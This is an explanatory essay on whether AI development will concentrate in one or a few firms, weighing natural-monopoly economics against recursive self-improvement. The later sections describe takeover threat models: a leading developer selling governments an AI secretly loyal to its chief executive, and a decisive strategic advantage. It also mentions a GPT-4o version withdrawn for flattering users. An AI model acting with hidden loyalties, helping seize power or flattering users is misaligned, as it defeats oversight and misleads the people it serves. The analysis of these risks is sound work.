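# Natural monopoly and self-improvement as forces toward concentration in AI development

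## What does concentration in AI development mean, and what could drive it?

AI development is concentrated when one company, or a very few, can build the most capable AI systems and everyone else must buy from them, copy them or do without. There are two main arguments for expecting this. The economic argument is that the best models cost so much to build, and so little to copy and run, that the market may have room for only one or a few makers. The technical argument is that once AI systems do the work of improving AI, the company with the best system may be able to improve it faster than its rivals can improve theirs. Several companies compete near the top today, so both arguments are about where the industry is heading.

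### Making and selling a frontier model

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each model has a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for any given input. The developer sets the weights through training, which means feeding an enormous body of text and other data through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the data well. Cheaper rounds of further training on chosen examples, called fine-tuning, then adapt the model for conversation, programming or a particular customer's business. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

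Running a finished model is called inference. The developer pays for training once, but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. Both require compute, meaning chips and computing time on them. *Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper by Korinek and Vipra (2024), cites an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to what they cost to produce. These small charges still add up to a very large bill. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense equalled about 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

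Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access by subscription or by the token. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, modify and run the model. Meta did this with its Llama series in 2023. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta earns its money from advertising, so a free model did not undercut its business, and that the first Llama was too far behind the frontier to attract attention unless it was free. Open release matters for concentration because any firm with chips can then sell inference on the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. A developer can also keep its best model solely for internal use.

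Developers are in the middle of a longer supply chain. In the chip layer, Nvidia designs most of the processors, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. In the cloud layer above it, Amazon, Microsoft and Google own data centres full of these chips and rent out time on them. The developers' models are the next layer, and applications such as coding tools, office software and customer-service agents are built on top of them.

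How concentrated AI looks therefore depends on the layer. In early 2024 one estimate put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98%, while the models trained on those chips were close substitutes. Some companies also span several layers. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out cloud computing, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Gmail. Others depend on a supplier that is also a rival. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models.

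### Three things that "concentration" can mean

People who worry about concentration in AI often mean different things by it. A competition lawyer usually means market share, the fraction of sales or users that goes to each company. An AI researcher may mean a capability gap, which is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's at a given moment. Someone who studies coups or wars will care about power over other people and states, which depends on whether anyone can still refuse the company, regulate it or defend themselves against it.

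A company can have a large lead in market share with only a small lead in capability, as OpenAI did in 2024. At the end of 2023, products from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. By September 2024, Korinek and Vipra report, 14 companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4, the model on which OpenAI had built that lead. OpenAI still had far more customers, but in blind comparisons by users, its newest model beat Google's only about 52% of the time.

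The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose company A sells to 70 of every 100 customers and company B to five, but B has an unreleased model far better than anything A has, and its staff are using it to design the next one. An official who looks only at revenue will conclude that A dominates and B hardly matters, even though B is well ahead in capability. That lead does not by itself give B power. B has little power if its government can inspect the data centre, cut off the electricity and arrest the executives, but a good deal if the model can break into the government's computers faster than anyone can repair them.

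### The economic argument

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it at lower total cost than two or more firms could. The usual examples are water mains and electricity grids, where a second network on the same street doubles the expense without reaching more customers. John Stuart Mill made this point in 1848 about London, where several gas and water companies maintained separate works that a single company could have run more cheaply. Korinek and Vipra apply this reasoning to AI. The cost of training a frontier model does not depend on how many people use it, and one model can serve many trades, from copy-editing to health advice. As each generation costs more to train, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra see this as "a growing force towards natural monopoly", but they add that better models also enlarge the market,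 and it was unclear to them whether investment needs or expected profits would rise faster.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) disputes even the qualified version of this claim. It argues that models have become a commodity and that no company can capture the whole market for them, because several models are roughly equal and open ones are improving outside any single company's control. This is a fair description of recent competition but a weaker forecast, since an industry can have many evenly matched firms and still lose most of them when the next round of investment becomes too expensive.

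### The technical argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better.

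In Good's account, humanity falls behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), asked whether rival developers would fall behind too. His answer depended on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none need ever be far ahead. For takeoffs of intermediate length, either outcome is possible. For comparison, Bostrom examined six military and space technologies of the Cold War, such as the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, and found that the second superpower trailed the first by between one month and five years.

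Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. The entry also notes that the ability to destroy or threaten the world may fall well short of the ability to dominate it. A project could have a decisive strategic advantage without using it. If it did use it to suppress all competitors, it would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a tyrant, an AI or a democratic world government.

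*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, collects three early objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills that can't all be improved in one place, so one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, found little evidence that extra funding reliably speeds up a technology, which casts doubt on the idea that extra machine effort would. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, suspected that AI might hit a "wall" of growing complexity.

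Hanson's premise looks weaker now that a single training run improves a model at law, chemistry and programming together. His conclusion has held up so far, since no project has yet outpaced the rest of the world. By March 2025, Bengio thought superintelligence was possible in as little as five years, according to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The dispute still centres on Grace's question of how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the feedback from self-improvement is not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

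### How the two forces could combine

Either force could concentrate AI development without the other. Training costs could reduce the market to one company even if AI never did any research. That company would resemble an electricity utility, in that it would dominate sales but regulators could readily constrain it. Self-improvement could also open a wide capability gap in a market with a dozen sellers if one of them automated its research before the rest.

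But the two forces could also reinforce each other. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a company with better internal models makes faster progress on the next version and steadily extends its lead, so long as further progress does not become too hard too quickly. Customers then move to the better model, and the company can spend the revenue on more compute for research. The compute needed for training also helps the leader. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so a company that has just trained an AI capable of research already has the hardware to run a great many copies.

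But self-improvement could also weaken the case for natural monopoly, because research that makes training more efficient lowers costs for any followers who learn the method. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's leading reasoning models of the time with a system that reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. The effect depends largely on whether the leader can keep its discoveries to itself.

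In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that the distribution of power depends on which layers of the industry AI must improve for progress to take off. If better software is enough, power goes to whoever owns the algorithms and existing chips, most likely in the United States. If AI must also design better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain some power through their semiconductor firms. If robots must build the chip factories as well, power spreads across the whole industrial base, and China and the Gulf states become more likely to play a large part.

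### Why this is a question about catastrophic risk

Governments have long experience in dealing with monopolies that overcharge their customers, but a company far ahead in AI might be able to resist the government. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that defence against AI increasingly requires AI. Once AI systems can find software flaws very quickly, only other AI systems can repair those flaws in time, and defence against fraud, propaganda and drones may come to require AI too. As long as several companies have comparable systems, a government can use one company's system to guard against another's. But if one company's system is vastly better than the rest, the police and the army must rely on it for protection from the company that built it. That company might sell them a system secretly loyal to its chief executive, or sell to nobody and use its AI to develop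 weapons. Cotra ties this scenario to a fast takeoff, in which a lead of a few months becomes an enormous capability gap.

American restraint after 1945 is not much of a guide to whether a company in that position would use its advantage. The United States alone had nuclear weapons until 1949, and may have been able to keep its monopoly by force. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike, but the government did not attempt it. Bostrom writes that people in such a position are usually restrained by the deaths it would cause, uncertainty about the result, and the fear among conspirators that some of them will next turn on the others. Superior technology could reduce the deaths, and a company with a workforce of obedient AI systems would not have to rely on conspirators who might turn on each other.

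A better reason to doubt that a company could take control on its own is that governments can notice its progress and intervene. Bostrom expected states to nationalise any project that seemed close to takeoff. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company account for only about 8 percentage points of that, mainly because a company must first get past its own government. Most of the remaining risk involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who joins forces with the leading company. These figures are gut estimates fed through a simple model, and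 their ranges are wide.

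## Do the costs of building AI models create a natural monopoly?

The costs of building AI models create a natural monopoly in the textbook sense, because one company could almost certainly supply the market at a lower total cost than two. But the same is true of many products that several firms sell at a profit, so this is a poor guide to how many developers will survive. That depends mainly on the cost of developing a model relative to the size of the market it can serve, and on how fiercely developers compete on price.

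### When one firm is cheaper than two

Let C(q) be the lowest cost of producing a quantity q. Economists call costs subadditive if one firm can produce any given total more cheaply than two firms that split it:

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

Suppose a developer pays a fixed cost F to create a model and then a constant cost c each time somebody uses it, so that C(q) = F + cq. If two firms serve q₁ and q₂ uses, together they spend 2F + c(q₁ + q₂), because each must create its own model. A single firm serving all those uses spends F + c(q₁ + q₂). The difference is F, so costs of this kind are subadditive whenever F is above zero, however small it is. The same is true of spreadsheet programs and almost anything else that somebody must design once and can then copy.

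The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib dispute this conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They give the example of a ping-pong ball factory, which is expensive to build and cheap to run. Once the factory is at full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. This is true of factories, but an AI developer that runs out of capacity needs more chips, not another training run, because it can copy its existing model onto them for almost nothing. A chip shortage will raise c as the industry grows, but it will do so as much for two firms as for one.

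The more useful questions are how much spending a second firm duplicates and whether it can earn back its fixed cost, F. Goldstein and Salib suggest that training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion, and that running models for ChatGPT's 900 million users costs something like $5 billion. On those figures, one developer would spend $6 billion, two sharing the same users would spend $7 billion (about 17% more), and three would spend $8 billion (33% more). In general, each extra firm raises the single-firm total by a fraction F/(F + cQ), where c is the cost of serving one unit of use and Q is the total amount of use. If training cost $5 billion and serving cost $1 billion, a second firm would add 83%, and AI would look much more like a natural monopoly such as water supply.

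Both inputs are rough, but if 17% is anywhere near right, duplication adds only a modest expense in exchange for competition. The second firm's spending can also be useful, since that firm may try a method the first rejected. Goldstein and Salib think competition now produces innovation worth far more than the duplicated training costs.

### How many firms can recover their costs?

A second developer may be worth the cost to society, but it will enter only if it expects to earn back F. Economists have two standard models of what it can expect to earn, and their predictions are very different.

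In Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, each firm decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price settles at the level where buyers will take the total. This is a tolerable approximation for an industry whose firms must reserve data-centre capacity long before they sell it. Suppose that demand follows a straight line, p = a − bQ, and that n identical firms have running costs of c per unit. Each firm then sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units at a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying these gives its gross profit (revenue less running costs, before subtracting F), which is S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b.

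S is a measure of market size, equal to four times the gross profit that a monopolist would earn. New firms enter as long as gross profit covers F, so entry stops when S/(n + 1)² = F. Rearranged, that is

n = √(S/F) − 1

rounded down to a whole number. F has to be an annual figure here, because a frontier model goes out of date within months and its developer must pay for another.

| Market size S | Fixed cost F | Firms that survive | Gross profit of each |
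|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $4bn | 4 | $4bn |
| $100bn | $16bn | 1 | $25bn |
| $400bn | $16bn | 4 | $16bn |
| $400bn | $4bn | 9 | $4bn |

When F rises from $4 billion to $16 billion in a market of constant size, three of the four firms disappear. The survivor makes $9 billion a year after paying F, but no other firm has a reason to enter, because two firms would each earn a gross profit of only $11 billion and lose about $5 billion after paying F. If the market quadruples along with the fixed cost, all four firms survive, because the number of firms depends only on the ratio of S to F. Since it depends on the square root of that ratio, the number of firms grows more slowly than the market. With F held at $4 billion, quadrupling the market raises the number of firms from four to nine.

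Price competition is much harsher when products are identical. If two developers sell the same thing and either can win every customer by charging slightly less, they will undercut each other until the price equals c. At that price neither recovers any of F. A potential entrant that foresees this will stay out, so the market will have one firm whether F is $16 billion or $16 million. Fierce price competition today therefore doesn't rule out monopoly later, and may even lead to it.

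In 2024 the market looked close to this case. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 18 months. The leading developers' prices were reportedly so close to their running costs that Korinek and Vipra thought the market resembled Bertrand competition, the economists' name for the price war just described.

At least one developer now charges well above the compute cost of serving its customers. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows that serving customers took less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, or less than $3 billion, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Revenue over the same six months was $16.3 billion, more than five times the compute cost of serving customers. A company could not keep that margin for long if its product were identical to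 its rivals'.

Goldstein and Salib's explanation is that the products differ. Some users find Claude's manner less irritating than ChatGPT's. One model may be better at writing code, while another solves a mathematics problem that the first can't. Customers will keep paying for both even if one is better on average, so more than one firm can recover its fixed costs.

### The case for natural monopoly

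The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made an early version of the argument in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), before ChatGPT existed. Training a system takes a great deal of computation and answering a query takes little, so the average cost per query keeps falling as queries accumulate. Narechania concluded, in a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, that such systems "seem computationally subadditive". But Narechania conceded that the fixed costs of software were, in absolute terms, "not all that high" compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid, so competition in software wasted less. That concession fits frontier AI poorly, because Anthropic's compute bill for six months would pay for several gas-fired power stations.

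In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) applied the argument to large language models. Writing when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, they expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. One reason was economies of scale, meaning that the average cost per unit falls as output grows. A $1 billion training run costs $10 per user if 100 million people use the model, but $1 if a billion do.

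They also pointed to economies of scope, which exist when one firm can make several different products more cheaply than separate firms could. One general model can serve many trades, but a company that built a frontier-quality model only for lawyers would still have to pay most of the same F and recover it from lawyers alone. This makes it harder for a small firm to survive in a niche that the big firm serves badly, although the small firm can adapt somebody else's open-weight model instead of training its own. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* lists scarce talent, data, computing power and intellectual property as further barriers.

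A year later, when 14 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, Korinek and Vipra revised the paper and concluded more cautiously that fixed costs and the market were both growing, and that either could outpace the other. Both trends were visible in 2024. In March, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in a deal that included a $650 million licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspected that the cost of keeping up was an important reason for these exits. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's xAI reached third place on a leading ranking of models 17 months after its founding.

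Korinek and Vipra say xAI's rise showed "how contestable the market for frontier AI systems is" for anyone willing to spend enough. In economics, contestability is a demanding condition. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed the theory in 1982 for markets that a firm can enter and leave without losing money. If a monopolist in such a market charges too much, another firm can enter, undercut it, take the profits and leave. This threat keeps prices down even if the monopolist never has an actual competitor.

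AI meets only half of this condition. xAI showed that a newcomer can enter quickly, but one that fails cannot get its money back. It can rent out its chips, but nobody will pay much for last year's second-best model. Contracts for computing capacity make leaving even harder. Anthropic's filing lists seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion in total, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 70% of that sum is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. Frontier AI is still open to entrants who are very rich and prepared to lose their investment, which is a real check on the leaders, but a much weaker one than Baumol and his colleagues had in mind.

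*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), published by the think tank RAND, adapts five criteria for natural monopoly to the way developers make models: a homogeneous product, economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects and economies of scope. Frontier AI in 2026 clearly has economies of scale and scope, and a large part of its costs are sunk, meaning that a firm cannot recover them by leaving the market. It fits the other two criteria less well. The leading models are good substitutes for many tasks, but the margins above suggest that customers do not regard them as the same product. Network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as others join, are weak because a ChatGPT user gains little directly from another person's subscription, though data from users may still help the largest developers indirectly.

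Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk treated the acquisition of compute, training data, and research and development as fixed costs, and inference compute as a less significant variable cost. This is nearly the reverse of Goldstein and Salib's account, in which serving users costs five times as much as training. Much of the disagreement about natural monopoly is over which account is right.

### How cheaply can followers catch up?

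Goldstein and Salib accept that the best model in the world is enormously expensive to train. Their main argument is that matching it costs far less a few months later, so its developer has only a short time to charge monopoly prices.

They cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every eight months. They write that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, a competitor could have waited a few years, built a parallel line for a small fraction of the price, and competed on fares. The second line would still have been a duplicate, but it would have cost too little for the duplication to matter.

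DeepSeek is their main example of falling training costs. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which was considerably better than GPT-4 and cost a little over $5 million to train. If GPT-4's training cost had followed the trend of halving every eight months, it would have fallen to about $16 million by then, so DeepSeek did better than the trend. Prices also fell. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and then $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025.

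They also argue that a model's ability improves as a power law of training compute, so each further improvement of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, halving the error takes about a million times as much compute. But this also helps developers who are behind, because one with a tenth of the leader's compute has an error only 12% higher.

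Whether 12% is a small difference depends on the work. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish it 13% of the time. To a customer who wants the whole task done, the better model is worth nearly three times as much, although the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Such differences should matter more as developers sell more agents that work unsupervised for hours.

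DeepSeek may have been an unusually good case, so the average cost of following also needs checking. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that spending on compute for frontier systems has grown about threefold each year. If today's frontier run costs $1 billion, the frontier run of a year ago cost about $320 million, and at Epoch's rate of improvement a follower could repeat it today for about $115 million. Staying only six months behind would cost about $340 million. A year's delay therefore saves almost nine-tenths of the cost, which supports Goldstein and Salib. A six-month delay saves about two-thirds, which is a large discount, but they overstate it by calling that "cheap". The estimate also assumes that followers learn better methods as soon as leaders do, whereas if leaders keep their methods secret, only the leaders' costs fall.

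Goldstein and Salib infer that, after DeepSeek arrived, a frontier developer could charge monopoly prices only for what its best model could do and no open-weight model could. This is logically right, but the market for those extra capabilities has turned out to be very large. Anthropic had 950 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year in September 2025 and 11,900 according to its 2026 filing, as Tully reports. These companies could have downloaded a free model, but most presumably considered one and decided that the difference was worth the money.

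Goldstein and Salib have a strong case that no single firm will monopolize the market for AI that is roughly as good as last year's best. Their argument is weaker for the frontier, where a developer must pay the full cost over and over. A company can also face dozens of cheap competitors in ordinary chatbots while being one of two that can build the system a government most wants to buy.

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

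The figures of $5 million for DeepSeek and $1 billion for GPT-5 cover only the final training run. Before that, researchers test ideas on smaller models and reject most of them. Some large runs fail. Developers also have to pay staff throughout, and the best are very expensive. Korinek and Vipra warn that published estimates usually leave out the trial runs, so the true compute cost is higher.

Goldstein and Salib respond to this objection in a footnote. They point out that OpenAI has research costs too, so counting research for both companies doesn't change the comparison with DeepSeek much. They add that now that somebody has done the research, anyone can build a model at V3's level for about $5 million. This is a good answer about the cost of reproducing a known model, but not about the cost of competing at the frontier, where each company must still do most of the research for its next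 model itself.

In 2026 company accounts began to show how large that cost is. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute bill for the first half of the year on research and development, according to Downing. That is at least $4.5 billion in six months, or $9 billion a year, excluding salaries. With that spending in the formula for waste, a second firm that repeated Anthropic's research would add over 50% to the combined compute bill, compared with 17% using Goldstein and Salib's figures. For Anthropic at least, RAND's classification fits better than theirs.

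The 50% figure probably overstates the permanent burden of research. Anthropic is growing very fast, so in any half-year it pays for research on a future model while collecting revenue from a smaller, current one. If growth slows, serving customers should account for a larger share of costs. A rival also wouldn't have to repeat all of the research.

OpenAI's accounts are less detailed but point to costs of the same order or larger. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) describes audited documents that put the company's total spending in 2025 at $34 billion, including the cost of running ChatGPT. Its revenue that year was $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Even a third of that spending would be eleven times the supposed cost of training GPT-5, if that was the share that went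 on developing models.

Can more than one firm recover sums like these? Anthropic is roughly breaking even. EconoTimes reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, while Tully puts the result at a profit of $1.62 billion, excluding share-based pay and some other non-cash items. At the end of 2025 Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, and by the second quarter of 2026 it took in more than two dollars. OpenAI still depends on its investors' money. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

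Losses alone do not prove that the market is too small for both companies. Goldstein and Salib attribute them to investment in research and growth, and a company that expects its market to multiply would be foolish to stop investing now. But investors also financed years of losses at the early internet platforms. Korinek and Vipra note that those losses became unsustainable, most of the contenders dropped out, and the few survivors earned monopoly profits. While investors are covering losses, the number of frontier developers reflects how many they hope the market will support, which may not be how many it can support.

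The accounts also bear on a question that Korinek and Vipra left open in 2024, whether fixed costs or the market would grow faster. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its spending on compute grew less than fourfold. Korinek and Vipra used an estimate of $3 billion for the entire generative AI market in 2023. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These figures suggest that the market has been growing faster than fixed costs, which would leave room for more firms. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one unusually successful company, some of whose growth may have come at its rivals' expense. Costs may also be about to catch up, since Anthropic has signed $630 billion of infrastructure deals, equal to more than nine years of revenue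 at the third-quarter rate.

The monopoly that pessimists predicted has not appeared so far. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, an article on the competition-law blog TOTM, argues that several years of investigation and investment have produced no identifiable, durable market power. This is a fair criticism of those who expected a monopoly by now, but it is weaker against Korinek and Vipra's revised argument, in which the number of firms falls only if fixed costs grow faster than the market.

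### Why a larger market may not bring more firms

Developers choose how much to spend on a frontier model, and they spend more when there is more to gain. The calculations so far have instead assumed that this cost, F, is fixed.

The economist John Sutton worked out what follows from this in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which compared twenty food and drink industries across six countries. In industries such as salt and sugar, where buyers care little about the brand, a firm's main fixed cost was its plant. A plant costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so larger markets could hold more firms. In industries such as frozen food and soft drinks, firms could win customers by advertising. Larger markets in these industries mostly led to larger advertising budgets, and a few firms kept a big share however much the market grew. Sutton called the advertising an endogenous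 sunk cost, because competition within the industry determined its size. He extended the theory to research and development in *Technology and Market Structure* (1998).

A larger market can raise the cost of staying in it. Suppose a research programme costs $3 billion and will make a model good enough to win an extra tenth of the market. If the industry's gross profit is $10 billion a year, the programme brings in $1 billion a year and may not pay for itself before rivals catch up. If gross profit is $100 billion a year, the programme brings in $10 billion a year, and any developer that doesn't fund it will lose customers to one that does.

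In the extreme case, the fixed cost F in the Cournot formula rises in proportion to market size S, so that F = kS. The number of firms is then n = √(1/k) − 1, which doesn't depend on market size. If k is 4%, there will be four firms whether the market is worth $100 billion or $10 trillion, and if k is 16%, there will be one. Korinek and Vipra ask whether investment or the market will grow faster, and part of the answer is that market growth causes the investment.

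Frontier AI has the features that Sutton's argument needs. Spending on compute improves quality unusually reliably, as the scaling laws describe, and customers can switch to a better model fairly easily. The companies also behave as the theory predicts. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion, and by July it had raised the figure to $856 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. Expected growth in customers could also explain plans like OpenAI's, since serving more customers takes more chips. But it can't fully explain the spending of a developer that uses most of its compute for research, as Anthropic does.

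Sutton's result is a limit on how fragmented an industry can become, but it does not imply that only one firm will remain. In many of the industries Sutton studied, several large firms competed for decades. The limit also depends on how many customers a better product draws away from other kinds of product. If buyers of coding agents, medical advice and video generation all want different things, a company that spends heavily on one will not drive out specialists in the others. Economies of scope weaken this protection for specialists, because the same improvement in a general model tends to help with all three uses.

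The escalation would stop if year-old models became good enough for most work. Extra spending on quality would then win few customers, so F would level off, and further growth in the market would make room for more developers, much as it did in salt. That point still seems some way off, since growing numbers of businesses signed up for expensive models in 2026 even though free ones were available.

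## What besides training cost favours the largest developers?

A developer with more customers can spread the cost of training more widely. It may also learn more from customer data, lose fewer customers to rivals, and get chips and money more easily. When advantages like these grow with size, an industry of several evenly matched companies can quickly become an industry of one or two, a change economists call market tipping.

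Digital platform markets tipped toward a few dominant firms in the 2000s, and Korinek and Vipra think AI could follow. They attribute the tipping to economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from users' data, and inertia among users. AI has large economies of scale and scope but weak direct network effects, so the comparison depends mostly on data and inertia. Korinek and Vipra treat control of chips and cloud computing as a separate danger. Access to capital should also be treated as one, because a frontier developer may lose money for years before it finds out whether its business can be profitable.

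### Do more users make a better model?

Tejas Narechania, who made the early case for machine learning as a natural monopoly, thought the first product in a market would get better training data than its competitors because the data would come from real customers. The data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users, who supply more data.

How far this loop goes depends on how much the next batch of data improves the product. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, modelled firms that improve their products by learning from customers. They showed that a firm's advantage depends on the shape of its learning function, which relates the data it has collected to the quality of its product.

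Learning from data can favour the firm that is behind, if the returns to extra data fall fast enough. Gans (2024) derived a result of this kind in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose that quality rises by one point every time a developer doubles its data. A leader with a billion conversations is then 3.3 points ahead of a follower with 100 million. New customers who will produce another 100 million conversations would add 0.14 points to the leader's model and a full point to the follower's. The follower's model would improve seven times as much from the same customers, so the follower has reason to offer them a bigger discount.

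But falling returns don't close the gap by themselves. If the leader in this example keeps collecting ten times as much data as the follower, it will stay 3.3 points ahead. The follower catches up only if it wins a bigger share of new users or if learning levels off. Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021) explains why the benefits of more data can level off, and why this is less likely with ordinary network effects. A firm that has enough data learns almost nothing from another customer, whereas a new member of a large social network still gives the others one more person to talk to.

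Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that user data now hardly matters. Developers once improved their models mainly by training them on more text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which engineers build a virtual environment containing problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This process doesn't require user data, and training on what users like can even do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, which Goldstein and Salib take as a sign that more user data eventually makes models worse.

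This is a good argument against the data loop, but a weaker reason to expect less concentration. Environments cost money to build and run, and the cost is about the same whether a developer has a million customers or a billion. If environments have replaced user data as the main source of improvement, part of the advantage of size now comes from spreading that fixed cost over more customers instead of from having more data.

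AI agents may also make user data valuable again. An ordinary chat log records what somebody asked and perhaps whether they liked the answer. A coding agent's log can also include every step the agent took, whether the tests passed and whether the programmer kept the result. Engineers otherwise have to construct similar data by hand. Goldstein and Salib concede a similar point about work that is hard to simulate. A model learning to be an electrician, for instance, might have to watch over video and direct a person doing the work.

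There is some evidence that such records are useful. In September 2025 the company behind the coding tool Cursor reported that it had retrained its autocomplete model on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A month earlier Anthropic had begun asking people on its consumer plans, including those using its coding agent, to let it train on their sessions.

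The Cursor result is about a narrow skill, knowing when a suggestion is worth making. Cursor was also much smaller than the frontier developers, which suggests that a specialist with a popular product can get this kind of data too. The leading developers also promise not to train on business customers' data by default, which excludes many of the most valuable records. No developer seems to have published a comparison of frontier models trained with and without customers' agent records. It's plausible that agents have revived the data loop by late 2026, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

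### Data from other businesses

Some developers have data they collected long before they sold AI. Google and Meta train on material from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and xAI trains on posts from X. Korinek and Vipra add that companies with such data have been restricting the crawlers that others use to copy it. News publishers did the same, and one study found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the big technology companies grew on an open internet, built a closed layer on top of it, and are now repeating the same exclusionary practices in AI.

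Sources disagree about how much data favours the largest developers. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) calls fears about data as a barrier overstated and warns that pre-emptive antitrust action could harm competition. Radsch's *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026) places data near the centre of market power, because dominant platforms use it to lock in customers and expand into neighbouring markets.

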